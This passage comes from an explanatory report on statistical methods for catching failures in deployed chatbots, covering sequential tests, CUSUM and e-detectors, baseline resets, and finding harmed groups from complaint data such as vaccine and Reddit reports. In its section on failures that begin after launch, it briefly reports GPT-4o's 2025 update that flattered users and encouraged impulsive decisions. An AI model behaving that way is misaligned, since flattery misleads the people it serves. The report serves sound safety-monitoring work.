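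Frequentists reply that a team still needs to know how often its procedure will raise a false alarm, and that a Bayesian calculation doesn't automatically keep that rate low. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulations, a team that stopped as soon as the probability of a benefit exceeded 97.5% wrongly found a benefit in 13.5% of trials of a useless drug. Reducing that error rate to 2.5% required raising the threshold to about 99.8%. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* describes coin-tossing simulations by John Kruschke in which a Bayesian stopping rule wrongly concluded that a fair coin was biased in just over 20% of runs. With repeated significance tests, that rate approaches 100%.

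Both sides are right, but about different quantities. The Bayesian probability is accurate on average across all cells, healthy and failing, if the prior matches how often and how badly cells fail. The false-alarm rate covers only healthy cells. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) shows how much the Bayesian argument depends on the prior. When the prior matched the true spread of effects, the odds that a declared benefit was real were 21 to 1, whether investigators looked at the data 50 times or 500. When the prior's spread was 20 times too wide, the odds were 2.5 to 1 with 50 looks and 1.5 to 1 with 500.

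According to Sokolova and Sokolov, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 allows both approaches. It lets drug companies adjust a Bayesian threshold until it meets a false-alarm limit, rely directly on the Bayesian probability if everyone agrees on the prior, or weigh how serious each kind of error would be.

The two approaches can also share a calculation. The Bayes factor is the factor by which the data multiply the prior odds. When the null hypothesis is a single rate, such as 0.5%, and the prior is fixed in advance, the Bayes factor is an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies. Kruschke's rule stopped at a Bayes factor of 3, for which the inequality allows false alarms in up to a third of runs. A threshold of 20 would have limited them to 5%.

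On the dashboard, the right prior can largely replace a correction for many tests. If 20 of 1,000 cells are failing, the prior odds that any one cell is failing are 1 to 49. To be 95% sure that a cell is failing, the team needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes a Bayes factor of 19 × 49, or 931. By Ville's inequality, the 980 healthy cells will produce on average at most 980 / 931, or about one, false alarm over the life of the dashboard. A team that started from even odds would need a Bayes factor of only 19, but the limit would rise to about 52 false alarms on average.

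## Detecting a failure that begins during monitoring

Many failures begin after launch, when the developer changes something. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In March and April 2026, three unrelated changes made Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, worse for some users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so users described very different symptoms. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of one of the changes. It was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug also cleared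 it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers had fixed all three by April 20.

A test that has accumulated evidence since launch is slow to detect a failure that begins later, because the new evidence must first offset months of good data. In the running example, the gambler who bets on a doubled failure rate loses money while the cell is healthy, and the logarithm of the balance falls by about 3.1 a week. After 26 healthy weeks, it is about −80. If an update then doubles the failure rate, the logarithm rises by 3.9 a week, so the gambler needs about 21 weeks to reach $20. The gambler would have reached $20 in less than a week if the failure had been present at launch.

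### A running total that cannot go below zero

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the problem to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Walter Shewhart's control chart raised an alarm when the latest measurement fell outside fixed limits. A dashboard that turns a cell red at 16 failures in a week works the same way. It ignores all earlier weeks, so it can take a long time to detect a small increase.

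E. S. Page's CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), published in 1954, adds up the evidence but never lets the total fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln Lₙ), starting from W₀ = 0

Here Lₙ is Wald's ratio for conversation n, which is 2 for a failure and about 0.995 otherwise. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold b. Because good results can't push W below zero, it never has to rise by more than b to set off the alarm when a cell starts failing, however long the cell has been healthy.

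Updating once a week keeps the arithmetic short. For a week with 2,000 conversations, the total changes by 0.698 for each failure, minus 10.08. Suppose the threshold is 14.5 and a faulty update arrives after week 4:

| Week | Failures | Change | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 19 | +3.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 22 | +5.3 | 8.5 |
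| 7 | 17 | +1.8 | 10.3 |
| 8 | 21 | +4.6 | 14.9 (alarm) |

The 16 failures in week 3 would have triggered the original weekly test, but here they only raise the total briefly. The total was last at zero at the end of week 4, which gives an estimate of when the trouble started. The team can compare that date with its record of updates.

### How often, and how soon

The average run length is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to the alarm. Raising the threshold lengthens both.

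A CUSUM with threshold b runs for an average of at least eᵇ observations before a false alarm. A threshold of ln(2,000,000), or about 14.5, therefore guarantees an average of at least 2 million conversations, or 1,000 weeks, between false alarms in each cell. Across 1,000 cells, that is at most about one false alarm a week.

The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain per conversation once the failure has begun. For a doubled rate, 14.5 / 0.00194 is about 7,500 conversations, or nearly four weeks. To detect a doubled rate within the three days OpenAI took to begin its rollback, a team would have to grade about 2,500 conversations a day in each cell.

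The guarantee is very conservative. If the normal rate is exactly 0.5% and the conversations are independent, the actual average run length at a threshold of 14.5 is about 800,000 weeks per cell, rather than the guaranteed 1,000. A threshold of 7.8 would be enough for 1,000 weeks and would cut the detection delay to about two weeks. Teams usually find such thresholds by simulation, which requires an accurate model of normal behavior.

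### A new gambler for every conversation

The Shiryaev–Roberts method, from the 1960s, comes much closer to its guarantee. Its recursion is

Rₙ = (Rₙ₋₁ + 1) × Lₙ, starting from R₀ = 0

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R can be read as the total money held by a group of gamblers. A new gambler with $1 joins before every conversation and bets that the failure is starting now. The gambler who joins when the failure begins has no earlier losses to recover. CUSUM tracks only the richest gambler's money, which can't exceed the total, so at the same threshold Shiryaev–Roberts never raises its alarm later than CUSUM.

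The guarantee follows from the same fair-game argument as before. After n conversations, the gamblers have brought in $n, so in a healthy cell their expected total is at most $n. This remains true if the team uses the data to decide when to stop. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, use this property as a definition. An e-detector is a nonnegative process M, starting at zero, that satisfies

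average of M at the stopping time ≤ average stopping time

for every stopping rule when nothing has changed. If the team stops when M reaches 2 million, the left side is at least 2 million, and therefore so is the average wait.

The next table compares the methods in the running example. In the last column, the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts gamblers bet on a 50% increase instead of a doubling.

| Method | False alarms a week in 1,000 healthy cells | Weeks to detect a doubled rate | Weeks to detect a 50% increase |
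|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly test, 22 failures | 0.7 | 3 | 19 |
| CUSUM, threshold 14.5 | 0.001 or fewer | 4 | 13 |
| CUSUM, threshold 7.8 | 1 or fewer | 2 | 6 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold 2 million | 0.8 or a little more | 2 | 6 |

When the rate doubles, the simple weekly test does almost as well as the others. Accumulating evidence helps much more with the smaller increase.

E-detectors don't require healthy data to follow one fixed distribution. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the basketball team the Cleveland Cavaliers, whose results varied from season to season. They assumed only that the team's average margin per game was no better than −1 point and that no single margin exceeded 80. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. When healthy behavior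 varies like this, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts with the guaranteed threshold, because a lower threshold found by simulation wouldn't be reliable.

A rule can have a long average run length and still raise many early false alarms. For example, a rule that raises an alarm immediately half the time and otherwise waits 4 million conversations also has an average run length of about 2 million. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that an e-detector with threshold b has at most a t/b chance of raising a false alarm within the first t observations. For a typical cell, this bound is 0.1% in the first week.

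Ramdas also shows that the false-alarm allowance can depend on the number of samples collected instead of the time elapsed. This matters for the Icelandic segment, which has only 60 conversations a week. A threshold of 60,000 (natural logarithm 11.0) is enough there for 1,000 weeks between false alarms. A CUSUM with that threshold would still need almost two years to detect a doubling of the failure rate. If the failure rate jumped to 5%, a CUSUM tuned to that rate would need about 155 conversations, or less than three weeks.

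### Why the first alarm can always be false

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that no procedure can guarantee both a long average run length and a low false discovery rate at every possible stopping time. If the average run length is finite, the worst-case false discovery rate is one.

Suppose no cell ever goes wrong, so every alarm is false. If the average wait for the first alarm is finite, an alarm is certain to come eventually. If a team waits for that alarm and then reports the flagged cells, 100% of the cells it reports will always be false alarms, however long the average wait is.

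This is a worst case, and a dashboard with real failures will usually do better, but the problem also appears in ordinary use. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 healthy data streams for 400 steps and applied an existing method that limits the false discovery rate to 5% at any step chosen in advance. When they stopped at the first alarm instead, 91% of runs produced a false report.

A team can avoid the problem by giving up the finite average run length, so that most healthy dashboards never raise an alarm. The team lets a new gambler join each week, but the one who joins in week j brings only $1/(j(j + 1)). Together the gamblers bring no more than $1, so their combined wealth is an e-process, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

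Later failures take longer to detect because gamblers who join later start with less money. The gambler who joins in week 27 starts with 1/756 of a dollar, which adds ln 756, or 6.6, to the evidence needed. With a $20,000 target, which allows a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole grid, detection takes about 8,500 conversations, or a little over four weeks. The gambler who had been betting since launch would need 23 weeks to reach the same target. If the failure begins after ten years of healthy data, detection still takes under six weeks.

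This is about twice the delay of Shiryaev–Roberts, which gives nearly one false alarm a week. Many teams would accept the longer delay for behaviors where a false alarm has serious consequences.

### An error rate that grows with time

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise called error over patience. It divides the error rate at the moment the team stops by the expected time until it stops, then takes the largest value over all stopping rules and all patterns of failure:

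error over patience = maximum of (error rate when the team stops / expected time until it stops)

To set the limit α, the team chooses an acceptable error rate q and the longest time B it expects to monitor before reporting. The limit is α = q/B. For a 10% false discovery rate and a year of weekly updates, α is 0.10/52, or about 0.0019. The false discovery rate is at most 10% whenever the team stops during the year, even if it stops at the first alarm.

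Their method keeps one e-detector per cell and applies the e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the detectors' values. With K cells, the threshold for flagging r of them together is

K / (α × r)

The proof is the same as for e-values, except that a healthy detector's average value when the team stops is at most the expected number of weeks, rather than at most 1. The false discovery rate is therefore at most α times the expected number of weeks.

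In the running example, the threshold is 520,000/r. The delays below are for a doubled rate, using the same approximation as for CUSUM:

| Cells flagged together | Threshold for each | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520,000 | 6,800 |
| 10 | 52,000 | 5,600 |
| 100 | 5,200 | 4,400 |

An update that damages many cells is therefore easier to detect than one that damages only one. In simulations with 100 streams, Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared this combined method with separate Shiryaev–Roberts charts that accounted for monitoring time but not the number of streams. When nothing changed, the separate charts gave at least one false alarm in 97% of runs and the combined method in 3%. When half the streams changed, the combined method took 77 observations to flag 80% of them, compared with 68 for the separate charts and 112 for a Bonferroni version.

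The guarantee covers only the cells that are red when the team stops. It does not cover a list of every cell that was ever red, or cells that fail, recover and fail again. The permitted error also grows the longer the team monitors, so a team that continues for a second year with the same threshold can guarantee only that the error is at most 20%.

### Monitors that try to say what changed

An alarm is more useful if it points to a cause. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in how the right answers depend on them. Its example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts admitting more young adults, a group the model already handles well, no alarm is necessary. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the model's predictions will be wrong even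 though the patients look the same.

WATCH runs two tests based on betting. One looks only at the inputs. When it detects a change, the software estimates how the mix has shifted and reweights the old data to match. The other test checks whether the model's errors are still unusual after this adjustment:

| Have the inputs changed? | Are errors unusual after adjustment? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
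| Yes | No | A mild change that the system can adapt to |
| Yes | Yes | Inputs too different from the earlier ones |
| No | Yes | A change in how answers depend on inputs |

Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical spending data by introducing a harmless shift in the patients after 500 cases. An ordinary betting test raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH did not. On photographs that became gradually brighter, WATCH raised no alarm for mild changes but did for the most severe one.

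WATCH was also faster than one method that tracks errors directly. After a harmful change in the medical data, WATCH detected the change after about 116 observations on average, compared with 537 for the other method at the same 1% false-alarm limit. But most of that advantage disappeared when both methods were instead set to run for a long time on average before a false alarm, with delays of about 102 and 111 observations. Prinster and colleagues later corrected a theorem that had omitted a necessary assumption, and they say the correction does not affect the experiments.

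WATCH was tested on small models that predict numbers or classify images, and the paper leaves chatbots to future work. WATCH also needs the correct answer for each case. A chatbot's grader can supply those answers, but only with the errors described earlier.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes a monitor for calibration, meaning how well a model's stated probabilities match what actually happens. For each prediction, the monitor records where the outcome fell within the predicted range, then ranks that position among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor learns which ranks have become too common, bets on them, and gives less money to later starting points, as described above. After an alarm, it estimates when the change began.

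Farran ran 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 stable observations followed by 2,500 after a change. The monitor gave a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The table shows how long this took and how accurately it dated the change, in observations:

| Type of change | Average delay | Average error in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting everything | 77 | 1 |
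| Gradual, affecting everything | 189 | 7 |
| Starting in one area and spreading in steps | 1,919 | 1,839 |

The last row is the most worrying for a safety team, because many faults start in a small part of the traffic. ADWIN, a popular detector, did better in this test, with a delay of 115 for the spreading change and false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. However, it has no guarantee for unlimited monitoring. Four of the other six detectors gave false alarms in over 90% of streams at their default settings.

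Farran's monitor also raises an alarm if calibration improves, and it can be slow to detect a change after a long stable period because so much old data shapes its bets. Farran suggests resetting it periodically.

### When the users or the season change

CUSUM can adjust for case mix by using a different normal rate for each kind of question. In the earlier example, exam season brought more hard questions from Portuguese speakers and doubled their rate of invented facts to 1%. An unadjusted CUSUM would probably raise an alarm within about a month.

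The adjusted version compares each conversation with the normal failure rate for its difficulty, which is 0.25% for routine questions and 1.5% for hard ones. A failure still doubles the ratio. A conversation without a failure multiplies it by 0.997 if the question is routine and by 0.985 if it is hard. Hard questions produce more failures, but the larger reductions from hard conversations without failures offset them, so the total still tends to fall. If the failure rate doubles within each level of difficulty, the total rises.

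Seasonal patterns are harder to handle because a new product has no earlier years to compare with. The team could compare the segment with others in the same week, but it would then miss a fault that affects every segment.

A monitor could also allow for a normal range. Suppose the rate in a healthy cell varies with the school calendar but never exceeds 0.75%. An e-detector that treats any rate up to 0.75% as normal keeps its false-alarm guarantee all year. But a failure rate of 1% is now much closer to normal, so a CUSUM with the 14.5 threshold needs about 38,000 conversations to detect it instead of 7,500. A reliable seasonal forecast would avoid most of that added delay.

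Monitoring tools can also raise alarms when neither the users nor the season has changed. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested common change-detection tools on 30 days of data with no change. One of them, the population stability index, raised an alarm nearly every day when the daily batch had fewer than 200 cases.

### When to reset the baseline

A new model may need a new baseline, which is the rate a chart treats as normal. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replaced one small language model with another in a system designed to keep its miss rate below 10%. Calibrating the new model on fresh data gave an average miss rate of 9.9%, while reusing the old model's scores gave 16.4%.

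Alarm settings don't always transfer between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied rules tuned on GPT-4o-mini unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM rule detected the change in only six of 18 shifting dialogues with the first model and one of 18 with the second. A simpler threshold rule detected more changes but also gave false alarms in six of 12 stable dialogues with the first model and three of 12 with the second. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a team may have to suspend its old statistical guarantees and rebuild them when the model changes.

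A new baseline takes a lot of data. An estimate of 0.5% from 20,000 conversations has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. If the true normal rate is one standard error higher, 0.55%, in every cell, the CUSUM with a threshold of 7.8 gives about four false alarms a week across the grid instead of one. In a typical cell, 20,000 conversations take ten weeks to collect, so the team needs the old baseline until then unless it grades more conversations or tests the model before release.

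Resetting the baseline too readily is more dangerous, because the new baseline can include the failures that the chart should detect. If an update doubles the failure rate to 1% and the team calculates the new baseline from the following month, the chart treats 1% as normal and raises no alarm. A baseline that updates automatically can also hide a gradual increase in failures. A failure rate that grows by 5% a month is about 80% higher after a year, although no month looks much worse than the one before.

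The team should therefore decide separately whether to restart the running total and whether to change the baseline. Restarting the total after a known update does no harm, since the baseline, the failure rate that counts as normal, stays the same. Changing the baseline means accepting the new rate as normal, so someone should first compare it with the old rate and read some of the failures. A fixed limit on the failure rate, such as 1%, protects against a series of baseline changes that each seem reasonable but add up to an unacceptable rate.

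## Finding harmed groups from user reports

Every method described so far needs a sample of conversations that includes ones where nothing went wrong. Regulators, journalists and outside researchers rarely have such a sample and may see only complaints. Developers have the same problem with harms that happen after a conversation ends, such as when someone stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice.

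Complaints alone don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and didn't report it. Complaints about AI products are also scattered. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, know of no public system in mainstream use that gathers individual reports about an AI product and analyzes them together. The best-known AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems. Social media fills part of the gap, and users' posts helped prompt OpenAI's sycophancy rollback. But that fault seemed to affect everyone and made for funny posts. A fault that affects only a small group may never get much attention.

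### Comparing shares instead of rates

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 8,000 speak Portuguese, and that 140 of its 1,000 complaints come from Portuguese speakers. They make up 8% of users and 14% of complaints, so the ratio is 1.75. The test asks whether the true ratio is above a factor β:

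share of reports > β × share of users

A high ratio can mean that a group suffers more harm or that it complains more readily. To separate the two, note that the ratio also equals the group's reports per user divided by the overall reports per user. Reports per user are the harm rate multiplied by the number of reports per case of harm. Therefore

ratio = relative risk × (reports per case in the group / reports per case overall)

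The relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the average harm rate. If the group files at most b times as many reports per case as the average, then

relative risk ≥ ratio / b

If Portuguese speakers over-report by at most 25%, b is 1.25, and a ratio of 1.75 implies a relative risk of at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, or at least 40% more harm than the average user suffers. If they complain twice as readily as average, the same ratio implies a relative risk of 0.875, which is slightly less harm than average.

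The value of b has to come from outside the database. More complaints make the ratio more precise, but they don't show why it is high. The group's reports per case also count mistaken reports, so b must allow for groups that often blame the chatbot for something it didn't do.

Comparing shares has two limitations. A fault that harms all groups equally leaves every ratio at 1, however bad it is. A group with more than half the users cannot have a ratio above 2, because its share of the reports can't exceed 100%.

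### Myocarditis in young men

Dai and colleagues tried the method on a known case. Some COVID-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and young men are at the highest risk. Doctors, manufacturers and patients report such problems to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database. Dai and colleagues took the myocarditis reports in the order they arrived and tested 29 groups defined by age, sex or both.

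The factor of 2 comes from assuming that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports. Under that assumption, a ratio above 2 means that at least some of the group's reports are genuine. This is a much weaker conclusion than a lower bound on the group's relative risk.

Dai and colleagues compared three tests that allow checking after every report. One is a betting-style test like those described earlier. The other two count a group's reports and raise an alert when the count exceeds the expected number by a wide enough margin. The approximate counting test calculates this margin from the group's expected share, which is reliable only in large samples, so they didn't let it raise an alert before the 25th report. The exact one bases the margin on the largest random variation that a yes-or-no outcome can have, which makes it valid at any sample size but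 slow to raise an alert. They applied Bonferroni's correction to all three tests, aiming for at most a 10% chance of ever wrongly flagging any group.

| Test | Men 18–29, factor of 2 | Males 12–17, factor of 2 | Men 18–29, factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate count | 34 reports (February 22) | 256 (May 10) | 70 (March 30) |
| Betting-style | 61 reports (March 23) | 241 (May 8) | 80 (April 5) |
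| Exact count | 69 reports (March 28) | 530 (May 30) | 111 (April 20) |

With a factor of 2, the betting-style test flags men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. The exact count test is only five days slower on the real sequence, partly by luck. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the betting-style test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of the orders, the exact count test in about 20, and the approximate test in all 100.

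The federal committee that advises on vaccines reviewed the problem on June 23, three months after the betting-style test's alert. By June 11, VAERS had received 1,226 reports of myocarditis, according to Gargano, Wallace and colleagues (2021) in *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients*. There were 40.6 reported cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29 and 2.4 per million in older men. The committee weighed these cases against the hospitalizations and deaths that vaccination would prevent, and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks in every group. An alert in March could have led to earlier warnings, but it would not have shown whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

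The three-month figure also overstates how much time the method would have saved, because Dai and colleagues knew which side effect to test. They point out that case reports published by doctors in early 2021 might have prompted someone to look at myocarditis, but a team without that hint would have had to watch many conditions at once. Correcting for 1,000 conditions as well as 29 groups would raise the betting-style test's target from 290 times the starting stake to 290,000 times, which is about 2.2 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. If the evidence had kept building at the same pace, the test would have needed about 135 reports to raise an alert. VAERS reached that total between April 20 and May 8, still well before the committee met.

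A more basic limit is that myocarditis is more common in young men even without a vaccine. If doctors had reported every case that followed a shot, young men would have been overrepresented in the reports even if the vaccine had caused none of the cases. Gargano and colleagues describe a comparison that fills this gap and needs no assumption about who files reports. In health records, myocarditis was more common in the week after a dose than 22 to 42 days after the second dose, particularly in younger males.

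The population shares were approximate too. The government published vaccination figures by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so Dai and colleagues multiplied them, which assumes that men and women of every age were equally likely to get vaccinated. The test also treats each group's share as fixed, although most of the youngest group became eligible only in May.

### Mortgage denials with simulated complaints

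In the vaccine data, nobody knows how readily each group reported. Dai and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they controlled the reporting. They used 2019 records covering about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income. They then simulated complaints from rejected applicants in three ways and ran each test on 100 random orderings. These are the averages for the betting-style test:

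| Who complains most | Highest over-reporting in any group | Reports until first alert, factor of 1.2 | Relative risk of flagged group | Reports until first alert, factor of 1.8 | Relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 times | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All rejected applicants equally | 2.3 times | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 2.7 times | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

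The results are better than the formula guarantees. If a group can over-report by a factor of 2.7, a ratio of 1.2 guarantees a relative risk of only 0.44, which is no evidence of harm. Yet the flagged groups suffered 65% more harm than average even when most complaints came from people with poor finances. The formula covers the worst case, in which the test flags the group that over-reports most.

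Raising the factor from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low factor and rerunning the test with higher ones, which these tests allow without further correction.

With a factor of 1.6 and complaints mostly from people with poor finances, the approximate count test raised its first alert after an average of 271 reports, compared with 1,688 for the betting-style test. But the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, so they were hardly worse off than anyone else.

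The relative risks are based on the share of a group's applicants who were financially healthy but refused. A group with a larger share of financially healthy applicants would score higher even if the lenders treated everyone alike, so the relative risks don't directly measure discrimination. This is the case-mix problem again, and complaints seldom contain enough detail to adjust for it.

### Finding new topics on Reddit

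Both tests began with a known harm and a list of groups, but chatbot users may be having problems that nobody has thought to list. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in 137,154 posts that 89,346 users wrote on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025.

The monitoring system PuLSE uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns recurring features from the posts and describes each post with a few of them. A language model then names each feature, for example "emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant." The network first learns 64 features from 16 weeks of posts. One test checks whether those features still describe new posts well. If they don't, the network learns a new set from all the posts so far, as it did in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.

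Other tests check whether particular features are becoming more common. Picking a topic because it has recently surged could cause false alarms, as picking Libra and Gemini did, so PuLSE starts a new betting-style test when a feature joins the watch list. Older posts define the feature and set its baseline, but only later posts count as evidence. Each feature gets a share of a 10% false-alarm allowance, and if the team drops a feature, its replacement can use that share. The limit applies only to the period since the list last changed, so a team that keeps changing the list could exceed 10% overall.

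Dai and colleagues tested whether the therapy feature had risen more than 5% above its earlier average. Starting from April 24, 2024, the alert dates were:

| Features monitored at once | Date of alert |
|---|---|
| 1 | October 20, 2024 |
| 3 | October 29, 2024 |
| 10 | November 14, 2024 |
| 64 | December 17, 2024 |

The October dates apply only if someone had already decided to watch therapy. Dai and colleagues picked that feature by hand after they knew the outcome. A team that didn't already suspect therapy would have had to watch all 64 features and wait until December. The quality of the features mattered more than their number. With the first set, learned in March 2023, the therapy test never raised an alert, even when it was the only test running. With the second set, one of the earliest alerts would have been for gratitude toward ChatGPT, which few people would have seen as a warning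 sign.

An alert in late 2024 would still have been useful. OpenAI had already named emotional reliance as a possible risk that August, but the posts would have shown that emotional use was growing. The most prominent public discussion came in 2025.

More posts about therapy do not necessarily mean more harm. Among posts about therapy alone, about 20% told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. A topic's share can also rise because people post less about other topics. If 2% of posts concern therapy and posts on everything else fall by a fifth, therapy's share rises to 2.5% with no increase in therapy posts. This effect could not explain the whole change here, since therapy rose from 0.7% of posts in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025.

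The study also can't pick out a harmed age group or language group the way the vaccine test did, because it tracks what people write about rather than who they are. Surveys show that Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. An older Portuguese speaker who gets bad advice about medication is unlikely to appear in the data.

Among people who post, complaints reflect how strongly they feel as well as how many are affected. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum received about 700 posts a day, up from its usual 125. At least 30% of the complaints about the new model involved emotional support or attachment, but OpenAI's own usage study had found that 1.9% of messages were about companionship and social or emotional issues.

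### When publicity produces reports

News coverage can multiply reports without any change in the product. In 2017, New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of side effects that followed. These rose from six a month before any coverage to about 26 a month after newspaper articles about unhappy patients, and to about 79 a month while television news covered the story. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month.

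MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice ordinary symptoms and blame the drug. Some viewers may instead have had real side effects and learned that they could report them, and the two explanations can't be told apart from the counts. News of these reports can also prompt more of them, and one broadcast announced that more than 200 people had already filed reports.

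Comparing each group's share of reports gives some protection against false alarms caused by publicity. If publicity triples everyone's reports, each group's share stays the same, while an alert based on the total would go off. The protection fails when the publicity concerns one group. Suppose a group with 10% of users suffers no more harm than anyone else and normally files 10 of every 100 reports. If a news story about that group triples its reports, it now files 30 out of 120, or 25%. The ratio of its share of reports to its share of users rises from 1 to 2.5.

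News coverage of vaccine myocarditis could have had this effect. *Political orientation of online media sources and reporting of Covid-19 vaccine myocarditis* found that months with more news stories about it also had more VAERS reports, with a correlation of 0.77. The stories may have prompted reports, the reports may have prompted stories, or both. A monitoring team can at least record the dates of major stories and check whether a group's share was rising before they appeared.

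### Groups that rarely complain

The opposite error, missing a group that was harmed, is harder to notice because it produces no alert. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) compared people who complained about companies with the companies' known victims, identified through law enforcement cases. Complaint rates were much lower in areas with large minority populations. Without the list of victims, these low rates could have been mistaken for a sign that fewer people there were harmed.

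A group that under-reports must suffer more harm before it triggers an alert. If Portuguese speakers file half as many reports per case as the average user, a factor of 1.75 flags them only when their relative risk is above 3.5. At three times the average risk, their ratio would be 1.5 and they would not be flagged. The test can therefore identify groups that deserve attention, but it can't rule out harm in the others.

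A group's share of all complaints can be a better baseline than its share of users, because it reflects how readily the group complains in general. For example, *Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Booster Doses Among Adults* reports that women accounted for 66% of all VAERS reports after booster shots, but men accounted for 26 of the 37 confirmed myocarditis cases (70%), about twice their share of all reports. This baseline doesn't help if a group is unusually reluctant to report a particular harm, such as advice about self-harm. It also doesn't help if the chatbot serves the group badly in every respect, because all the group's complaints then rise together.

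### Coordinated reports

The tests assume that reports arrive independently. A campaign breaks that assumption, whether its members are malicious or just encouraging each other to complain. With the settings from the vaccine test, 11 consecutive reports from a group with 10% of users would trigger the betting-style test at the start of monitoring. A campaign can also hide a problem. If a harmed group of that size files 30 of 100 complaints, 50 fake complaints from other groups cut its share from 30% to 20% and its ratio from 3 to 2.

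Counting each account once stops a single angry user from having this effect, unless that user has many accounts. On r/ChatGPT, only 32 users posted more than 50 times, so a handful of heavy posters probably did not drive the trends there. A developer can also check whether the conversation in a complaint took place. Outsiders can do this only if users share their transcripts, which people with the most sensitive problems may be least willing to do. Even a real transcript doesn't always reflect ordinary use. Dai, Raji and colleagues note that some posts about ChatGPT's sycophancy came from people who had deliberately provoked it.

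Checking reports can itself introduce bias. Early reports of myocarditis pointed to young people, so government physicians gave priority to cases in people under 30. Gargano and colleagues report that 323 of the 484 cases they reviewed met the official definitions. Giving younger people priority made medical sense, but comparing age groups by confirmed cases alone would have exaggerated the difference. A team that can't check every complaint should check a random sample from each group and adjust that group's total by the share that proves genuine.

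## Confirming an alert with fresh and targeted tests

Weekly counts, running totals and complaints all flag cells that look bad. A cell chosen that way will usually look better the next time someone checks, even if the chatbot hasn't changed. The team therefore needs a second test, on data that wasn't used to choose the cell.

### Why flagged cells improve by themselves

Suppose the team flags every cell with at least 18 failures in 2,000 conversations. In the running example, this will flag about 14 of the 980 healthy cells and 14 of the 20 cells with a doubled failure rate. The flagged healthy cells will average 19 failures that week and 10 the next, while the flagged bad cells will average 22 and then 20. The average across all 28 cells will fall from about 20.6 to 15.

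This effect, called regression to the mean, makes useless repairs look effective. If engineers respond to the alerts by rewriting the chatbot's instructions, failures in the flagged cells will fall by about 27% even if the rewrite does nothing. To find out whether the rewrite works, they can apply it to a randomly chosen half of the flagged cells and compare the two halves.

Selection also inflates the measured rate of real failures, and a stricter threshold inflates it more. A cell with a true rate of 1% averages 20 failures a week, but in the weeks when it reaches the Bonferroni threshold of 25, it averages 27.

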